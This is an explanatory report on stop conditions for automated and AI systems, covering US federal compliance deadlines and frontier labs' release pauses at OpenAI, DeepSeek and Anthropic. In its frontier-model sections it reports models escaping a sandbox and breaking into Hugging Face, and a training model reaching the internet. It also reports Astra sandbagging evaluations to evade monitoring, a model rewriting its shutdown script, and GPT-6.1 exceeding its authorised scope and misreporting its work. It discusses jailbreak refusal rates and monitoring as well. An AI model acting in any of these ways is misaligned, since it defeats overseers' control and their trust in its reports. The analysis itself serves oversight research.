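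Recourse costs money, and Wang and colleagues argue that this undercuts the efficiency that sellers promise. If the software flags 300 claims a month and a proper review takes three hours, the city needs 900 hours of work a month, or about six full-time caseworkers. The city can calculate this before signing the contract. If the reviews would cost more than the fraud they uncover, the software could save money only by skipping them, which would be unfair to the people it flags.

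### Who stops a failing system

Wang and colleagues describe several systems that organisations withdrew or rejected. They write that many decision-making systems were shut down only after researchers or journalists revealed how they really performed.

| System | Problem | What led to the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis tool | Much less accurate than Epic had claimed | The 2021 study, then news reports |
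| Oregon's child welfare tool | Concern about racial bias | Published criticism of a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |
| A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys | Patients whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant, which discouraged looking after them | Objections before anyone adopted it |

The three stops came at very different points. Critics objected to the kidney score while it was still a proposal, so no patient lost a transplant because of it. Oregon stopped after learning from another government's experience. Epic's customers had relied on the sepsis tool for years when the company stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version, but not the tool itself.

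These examples may exaggerate the role of outsiders, because a system that a company quietly drops rarely becomes a case study. Amazon, for instance, scrapped its internally developed recruiting tool after the tool marked down graduates of women's colleges. But in the Epic case, hundreds of hospitals had the patient records needed to test the tool, and nobody in them had a duty to do so. A written condition would have given at least one person in each hospital that job.

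## What happened when US agencies had to comply or stop?

Every US federal agency must have a chief AI officer, whose duties include this kind of checking. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave these officers a stop condition to apply. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring their riskiest AI into line with minimum practices, and had to stop using any that did not meet them. Journalists and auditors then tracked what the agencies did.

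### The rule

The requirement to comply or stop comes from Vought's memorandum M-25-21, whose main purpose was to speed up AI adoption. Agencies had to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and publish strategies for removing barriers to AI. But it also sets two stop rules for "high-impact" AI. Agencies must discontinue a use that lacks the minimum practices, and they must cease one whose risks they cannot properly reduce. The first rule is easier to check, because an outsider can see whether a test or an assessment exists without judging how much risk is acceptable.

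AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to housing, credit, jobs and government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. The output can be one principal basis among several. The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use that agencies presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, face recognition by law enforcement, hiring for federal jobs and decisions about benefits. An official can rebut the presumption by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons.

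The minimum practices are as follows.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for the results it expects in the real world, and plan how to reduce risks | Without access to the code or model, it can query the service or have the vendor run the test data |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, the data, the costs, the effects on rights and the benefit compared with the existing process | The independent reviewer works for the same agency |
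| Monitoring | Keep testing for harmful effects and for changes in the system or its setting | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and act on it | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Keep people able to intervene, and build in a fail-safe | The fail-safe applies "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
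| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | "Where appropriate" |

None of these practices sets a maximum error rate. The impact assessment ends with someone signing to accept the risk, and Vought encourages agencies to give that task to the official responsible for the project's results. A federal agency using the city's fraud software could therefore comply even if the software had a high rate of wrongful flags, as long as the agency had tested it, assessed it and offered appeals.

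An agency that cannot carry out a required practice can seek a waiver. The chief AI officer must sign it personally, after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, reconfirm it every year and publish a summary. But the officer who decides on waivers must also "champion" the agency's AI goals.

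### The 2024 version

The comply-or-stop rule was already in place under the Biden administration. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, divided risky AI into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses. Agencies had to apply stricter practices to both or end those uses, according to *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, from the federal technology news site FedScoop. The Trump administration's 2025 memorandum merged the two categories into one, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains.

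Otherwise the two policies are similar. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that both depended on whether AI was "a principal basis" for a decision, both presumed certain uses to be risky, and both let officials decide that a listed use did not qualify. Each set a date for ending uses that did not meet the requirements. So the stop rule survived the change to an administration that wanted faster adoption and fewer guardrails. Agencies had also had two years instead of one to prepare for most of the practices.

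### April 2026

After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The article names 15 of the agencies and gives no totals, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from it. Comparing the agencies' answers with their public inventories of AI uses is more informative.

| Agency | Its answer | Its inventory |
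|---|---|---|
| Labor | Fully compliant; paused or discontinued any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short | One high-impact use, with monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
| Veterans Affairs | Compliant | Compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
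| State | Decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Still checking its uses | One use relabelled; its only deployed high-impact use incomplete |
| Energy | No reply | Two deployed uses relabelled |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply | No update |

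Veterans Affairs had by far the most work to do. Its tools include some that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. A conditional stop works as intended when a tool moves back to pre-deployment and staff stop using it.

The EPA is the clearest example of the rule failing. Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements, and the agency described its checks as "underway". The memorandum allows waivers and pilots but not late completion, so without a waiver the EPA should have ended the use on 3 April. FedScoop reported no penalty for any agency that missed the deadline.

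Homeland Security had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and posted its update only in July. A partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days by April, which may explain some of the delay. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes the most notable cases of an agency retiring its AI tools. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate non-citizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. The score was a clear example of the individual prediction that Wang and colleagues oppose. ICE also retired a résumé-screening tool for job applicants that it had introduced only in January.

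It is unclear whether the stop rule was responsible for both, because Homeland Security did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, guessed that the Hurricane Score had simply not helped. No agency in FedScoop's two articles named a system and said that it had switched it off for failing the minimum practices. Labor came closest, but did not say which uses it had stopped.

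### Changing the label

An agency can also escape the rule by deciding that a use is not high-impact. The EPA did this with a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. Those changes may have been correct, since staff can use an office assistant for hundreds of tasks that don't involve decisions about people. But outsiders often cannot tell whether an agency is correcting a classification or evading the rule.

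Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the risk information it had previously published. Homeland Security did explain its downgrade of a visa database tool, saying that the tool worked as an advanced search function and was not a principal basis for any decision. Readers may disagree, because the tool uses face recognition to detect fraud, but they can at least assess the stated reason.

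ICE's licence plate tool had been operational since September 2025, and the January inventory marked all its safeguards "in-progress". In July ICE listed the tool as a pilot, which took it out of the rule's scope, and removed the safeguard entries. Certified pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, but ICE gave no justification for the change in the inventory. By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and published its safeguards.

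Government-wide figures suggest that these decisions matter. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 uses, of which 12 per cent were high-impact, compared with roughly 16 per cent in the two older categories a year earlier. Agencies had reported 2,133 uses in 2024, so the number under stricter rules rose from about 340 to about 430 even as the share fell. Part of the fall comes from NASA, whose reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it counted research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 per cent. Agencies also put 110 uses in a new category, presumed high-impact "but determined not", or about one for every four uses that kept the high-impact label.

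Many of these exclusions relied on the words "principal basis". The Department of Health and Human Services classified only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, and it had deployed neither. None of the four uses it had put in the stricter categories in 2024 kept that status. One helps staff track information about the parents of children separated from them at the border, and the department's reason for excluding it was that it only extracts data from scanned notices. A similar tool reads reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. The 2024 version was also supposed to recommend which reports to handle first, but that function is missing from the 2025 entry, so the department may have reduced the risk as well as changing the label. Leaving out a planned tool that would make the "first cut at scoring" scholarship essays is harder to defend.

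In August the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, extended this reasoning to recruitment. Its memo, described in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), concluded that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, although hiring is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The office argued that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that agencies would not have to test tools that summarise and recommend candidates before using them, even though such tools will strongly affect who gets hired.

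The office has a point, because a rule covering every document search would overwhelm agencies with assessments. But its argument depends on officials having time for a real review. In October an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If a recruiter has four minutes per candidate and accepts nearly every recommendation, the AI is in practice the principal basis for the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. That test would cover far more systems, though, including harmless ones.

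### Why there were hardly any waivers

FedScoop described the Department of Energy as one of the only agencies using a waiver. The waiver exempted a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned from independent review. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver.

Agencies that struggled to comply may have avoided waivers because they required more work than the alternatives. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a senior official's signature, a report to OMB, a public explanation and a yearly renewal. Relabelling a use requires one written notice and a published reason, which Homeland Security did not always supply. Missing the deadline required no paperwork.

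### What auditors found

Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside federal departments, could see more than the public. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), published on 12 May, found that the Department of Agriculture had not met the April deadline. The inspectors chose eight uses that looked high-impact and asked for the reviews that should have classified them, but the department's technology office had not performed or documented these as required. It had also not updated any of its policies for AI, and 73 of its 82 operational uses lacked the security authorisation that department rules require before a system goes live. The inspectors blamed a process that put adoption ahead of controls.

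The duty to discontinue applies only to high-impact uses, so if a system is never classified, nobody can show that the department broke the rule by keeping it on. This is a less visible way to avoid the duty than relabelling. The inspectors made four recommendations, none of which was to switch anything off. The department promised a standard impact assessment by the end of September and revised policies by the end of December.

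The Treasury's tax watchdog examined five deployed high-impact AI uses that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its enforcement work, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments made under older guidance. Only one had records of data quality tests. All five drew on a data warehouse whose web page advises users not to use it in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

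Unless the IRS held a waiver, the two unassessed uses should have stopped in April. In September, the watchdog recommended better documentation, and the IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026. This was reasonable, since an abrupt stop could disrupt enforcement, but it let the IRS comply seven months late instead of stopping.

An agency's report of no high-impact uses can mean little. The Small Business Administration reported none, but it published its first inventory only in March 2026, years after a law required one. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that officials had listed 21 uses internally in 2024 and told auditors that all were decommissioned, never deployed or paused by March 2025. The pauses were to review compliance with new executive orders and possible changes in priorities. All of this happened before Vought's April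 memorandum, so the memorandum did not cause it.

### What the public cannot see

Some of the most consequential uses are not in the inventories. The memorandum exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices and does not cover AI in national security systems. The Department of Defense does not have to list individual uses publicly, although its officials counted 378 as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Civilian agencies also leave out sensitive uses. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) found that 65 of the IRS's 126 active uses in June 2025 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research.

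Even for listed systems, the inventories mostly contain what each agency chose to report about itself. Readers can't tell from an entry whether a "retired" tool failed a test, cost too much or lost its sponsor, or whether the test behind a "compliant" label was any good. Homeland Security's January inventory listed a translation tool used in immigration interviews as not yet deployed. The July version gave its start date as June 2025, more than a year earlier.

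The inventories could also understate the rule's effect. They include projects in planning, but would omit any idea an official dropped in 2025 because it would never have passed an impact assessment.

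## When does a model's capability block its release?

The American rule on high-impact AI applies to particular uses, such as screening job applicants. A company that builds a general-purpose model can't list every use in advance, because the same model can write a condolence letter or look for security flaws in a bank's software. The largest developers therefore tie their stop conditions to what a model can do. Most use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have specified safeguards in place before release.

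### How a threshold works

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer names a danger that it can test for, such as attacks on well-protected computer systems.
2. Its staff test the model for that ability, usually with the filters off, because they want to know the most it can do.
3. They compare the results with a level that the company wrote down beforehand.
4. If the model has reached the level, the company must have the safeguards that go with it.
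5. If any of these are missing, the company holds the release until they are ready.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has two such levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, since it could do damage from inside the company's own network.

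Reaching a threshold therefore doesn't block a release by itself. A company may release a Critical model with adequate safeguards, but not a weaker model with poor ones. This procedure can fail in two places. If the tests miss a capability, the company never assesses the safeguards for it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring (*Safety overview*, 2026). The second weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as "adequate" while the launch is on hold.

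### Seoul and the EU code of practice

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds.

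That is a plainer stop condition than anything in the NIST framework, and it covers development too. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, and no outside body can penalise a breach. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause training if a model outgrew its controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

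The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is tied more closely to law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, and the code's safety chapter describes one way to do so. Companies that sign the chapter agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they have not, or can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model, keeping it off the market or withdrawing it.

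The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company defines risk levels by what models can do, and leaves a safety margin because its tests may be wrong. The company still decides what risk is acceptable, but it sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, including its reasons, before putting the model on the market.

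OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit these rules. Its assessments apply to models that the company has deployed externally. They cover internal deployment only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Two months later, problems began in internal testing.

### Astra reaches the threshold

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was not involved, but staff were already nervous when Astra's results came in.

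On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all tool-using work with the model, and promised to have government agencies and outside safety groups test it. An official quoted by Axios said the White House learned of the delay because OpenAI volunteered the information. No law or regulator required the pause. Under the 2025 edition of the framework, an internal advisory group recommends what to do and OpenAI's leadership decides.

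According to its announcement, OpenAI treated uncertainty about whether Astra was Critical as enough reason to act, without waiting for proof. The people who wanted to continue had to show that the model was below the Critical threshold, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers who wanted to delay had to show that launching was unsafe.

By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence of Astra's abilities. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests it also broke out of a well-protected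 browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary account. Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

OpenAI's response was narrower than the framework's text suggests. The 2025 edition required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met the Critical standard. OpenAI paused the work that fell short, continued smaller-scale training, and wrote much of the standard during August. It had named the trigger years earlier without specifying the required safeguards, so the people deciding which safeguards were sufficient were also waiting to restart the work.

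### What had to happen before training restarted

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Under new requirements, staff had to isolate any program that ran model-written code before continuing, and arrange the network so that one break-in would not open a path to the internet. They also ran smaller training jobs first to see how the models behaved.

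One requirement is a well-made stop condition. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The trigger, the action and the people responsible are all clear, and unresolved doubt leads to a stop. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

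The large run restarted on 28 August. The company itself decided whether it had met its new requirements, and it did not publish results that would let others check. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, approved of this kind of pause because its length depends on labs having enough time to meet reasonable safety bars. A conditional stop should work this way, but the pause will be short if the conditions are read leniently.

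### The September release

In early August, Axios reported that OpenAI would eventually release Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and called it the company's most capable broadly deployed model to date. It blocked the model's strongest hacking functions for everyone except a small group of testers, and planned to give more security workers access later.

OpenAI had judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". ISO's drafting rules would not allow such a phrase in a requirement, and the published figures show how much depends on it. In a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If an attacker tried ten times, and each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once would be about 59 per cent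 (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent. OpenAI also uses filters and watches accounts for suspicious behaviour, and the safeguards therefore depended heavily on these measures.

OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the company accepted that its limits on Astra would keep some agencies and businesses from using it to repair their own systems.

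### A second pause and a cancelled model

On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI restarted the large run, a research model in training found a gap in the network controls and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Either its August conditions had not been strict enough or staff had not fully met them.

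On 28 September the company also called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users accurately what it had done (AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026)). The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while AFP reported that OpenAI would not release the model. Either way, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because it behaved worse than its predecessor in alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people intend, and not because of a capability threshold. GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and still gone on sale.

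| What OpenAI held back | From | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in its research systems | July | Restored one workload at a time |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models | After the July incident | Paused for two weeks, then resumed on a smaller scale |
| Astra work below the new security standard | 7 August | Much of it still paused on 18 August |
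| The largest planned training run | August | Restarted on 28 August |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | Released on 3 September with hacking functions restricted |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September | Resumed after 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Called off |

Only the last row might count as a refusal to deploy, and it concerns one version of a model.

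The same day, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, of the kind aviation and nuclear engineers write. The company called such cases an "aspirational north star".

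By 18 November it described them as part of its process, in a statement on managing risk from training to release. Frontier training now ran without live internet access. A model had to be reviewed before it moved from research to staff use, and again before public release. A central system could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much better than an alarm that teams might debate for half an hour, but the 35 seconds start only after someone decides to stop.

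### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could see when Astra went on sale and which functions were missing, but not whether a training run had paused, whether the new controls met the company's standard, or how far GPT-6.1 had fallen short.

Testing a model is easier after release, and some results differed from OpenAI's. The company had built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, giving models very hard tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But on 28 September, 25 days after the launch, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks significantly more often than Sol, AFP reported. Both results can be true because the tests differed. A model may have learned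 to behave well in situations resembling a known incident and still misbehave elsewhere. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, made a similar point about GPT-6.1 in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, saying that training a model to pass the tests that exposed a problem may leave the cause untouched.

In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work inside the company. Their tasks include looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers and examining the largest training run (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the access was very narrow.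 She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which are better than a simple right of veto for the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

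These assessors can report on a decision, but the published terms don't let them stop a release. Barez welcomed the withholding of GPT-6.1 but still wanted independent oversight, arguing that such decisions shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed capability limits for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

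### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lets anyone download most of its models. On 3 December 2026, it published a policy for deciding when not to release a model this way. The policy covers four risk areas, nearly the same as those in the EU code: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek rates a model separately in each area because a model that is mediocre overall might still be dangerously capable in one.

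According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company rates each candidate relative to the strongest model that anyone can download and the leading closed models that developers can access online.

| Level | Ability in a risk area | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | After the standard safety assessment |
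| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the leading closed ones | After safeguards, tests without filters, a red-line analysis and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Only if the red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin, and the committee approves |

DeepSeek's red line is a level of risk that it treats as unacceptable. If the risk left after safeguards is too high, DeepSeek will not go ahead with releasing the model. It can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

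Relative levels are sensible in that publishing a model weaker than one already free to download gives criminals little that they don't have. But if a rival released a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be L1 in that area and would not need the red-line analysis, even though it might be well past the line. Each release can also make the next one look ordinary, much as each successful shuttle flight made the damaged seals look acceptable. OpenAI's definition of Critical does not depend on what its competitors publish.

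DeepSeek has partly allowed for the way small increases in risk add up. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, it records both how much a model adds to existing risk and the model's cumulative contribution. A reviewer who took the cumulative figure seriously might object to a fifth small increase even if the first four had each seemed harmless.

The comparison with closed models can also make the policy stricter for reasons outside DeepSeek's control. When OpenAI withholds Astra's hacking functions from ordinary customers, the best closed model that DeepSeek can test looks weaker, so a DeepSeek model would reach L3 in cybersecurity sooner.

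Outsiders will have trouble checking any of this. DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement, has set no numerical limits and has not promised to publish its safety margins. The committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and may invite outside experts. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that an L3 release requires internal written records, which would help investigators only if they could get them.

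DeepSeek promises that each model's public documentation will confirm the assessment, summarise the results and give reasons for the release. That would be a change for Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for about 31 (3.6 per cent) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

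### Why a download needs a stricter test

DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights, so approving one doesn't approve the other. The difference matters because publishing the weights can remove protections that justified a release. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rested on five protections: the model's trained refusals, filters on the service, monitoring of suspicious accounts, limits on who could use the hacking functions, and a system that stops unauthorised actions. If OpenAI had published the weights, the last four would have disappeared at once. The refusals would have lasted until somebody retrained the model to drop them, which skilled users can do cheaply.

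DeepSeek therefore tests models it may release for download with its online service's filters off. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, evaluated one of DeepSeek's models in November at the company's request. In one test, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40 per cent of runs without the filters and 12 per cent with them, ChinaTechNews reports. Testing only the online version would have understated the problem in a downloadable one.

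A developer also can't recall open weights if researchers find a new way to draw out a dangerous ability a year after release. Testing before release therefore has to cover what people might later make the model do, and a margin of safety makes more sense for open weights than for a hosted service. DeepSeek's policy includes such a margin at L3. At L2, staff should prioritize safeguards that keep working after release and consider releasing the model in stages.

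Withholding weights also prevents beneficial uses. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to anyone, and security teams can adapt one to defend their own systems. Researchers can study one without the developer's permission. If attackers already have an equally good model, withholding the weights mostly hurts these users. This is the strongest argument for DeepSeek's comparison with existing open models, but it holds only if the comparison is accurate in each risk area.

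### "Rarely whether to release"

According to DeepSeek's document, as quoted by Exame (2026), the question is rarely whether to release a model, but through which channel and under what conditions. This is fair for most models. A developer that can choose only between full release and none will be tempted to publish a model it has doubts about, because otherwise its work is wasted. Offering the model online gives it a third option. OpenAI did much the same with Astra when it limited the hacking functions to a few testers and sold the rest.

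The danger of treating release as the normal result, and leaving staff to look for the right conditions, is that anyone who doubts that any conditions would be enough has to argue against the whole process. A stop condition matters most in the rare cases that the remark sets aside. DeepSeek's own policy recognises those cases and rules out a release when the remaining risk is unacceptable. The test will be whether the committee ever uses that rule to keep a model off both channels. When the policy appeared, DeepSeek had not named any model that it would keep closed.

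Choosing between release channels also comes too late for dangers that arise before release. During OpenAI's own testing, its models broke into Hugging Face, and the September model reached the internet while still in training. Neither a ban on downloads nor a filter on the public service would have prevented those incidents.

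## Do stop rules last under competitive and political pressure?

OpenAI paused its work on Astra under its own policy, which it could change. Two other stop conditions were dropped before anyone used them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. In 2025 New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of models with unreasonable risks, but an amendment removed the ban the following year.

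### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first published framework of its kind, and 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels", groups of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic also described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

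The promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened the exception considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was firm. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic did not correct them.

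Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the commitment with two lists. The first contains what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, including protection against theft of model weights by well-resourced attackers. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

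Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### When Anthropic still has to delay

The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Three of its commitments depend on competitors. Two of these can require a delay, but only for "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research makes overall progress about twice as fast as before.

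| Situation | Commitment | Delay required? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
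| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The most likely situation is missing from the table. Suppose three companies reach this level within a few months of each other, and one has poor safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not every competitor can make a strong safety argument, so neither commitment to delay applies. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit, but it would have that freedom without any policy.

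The threshold may soon matter. The testing organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. That does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, since the policy compares progress in overall capabilities with the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much. Version 3.4 of the policy clarified that steady progress doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

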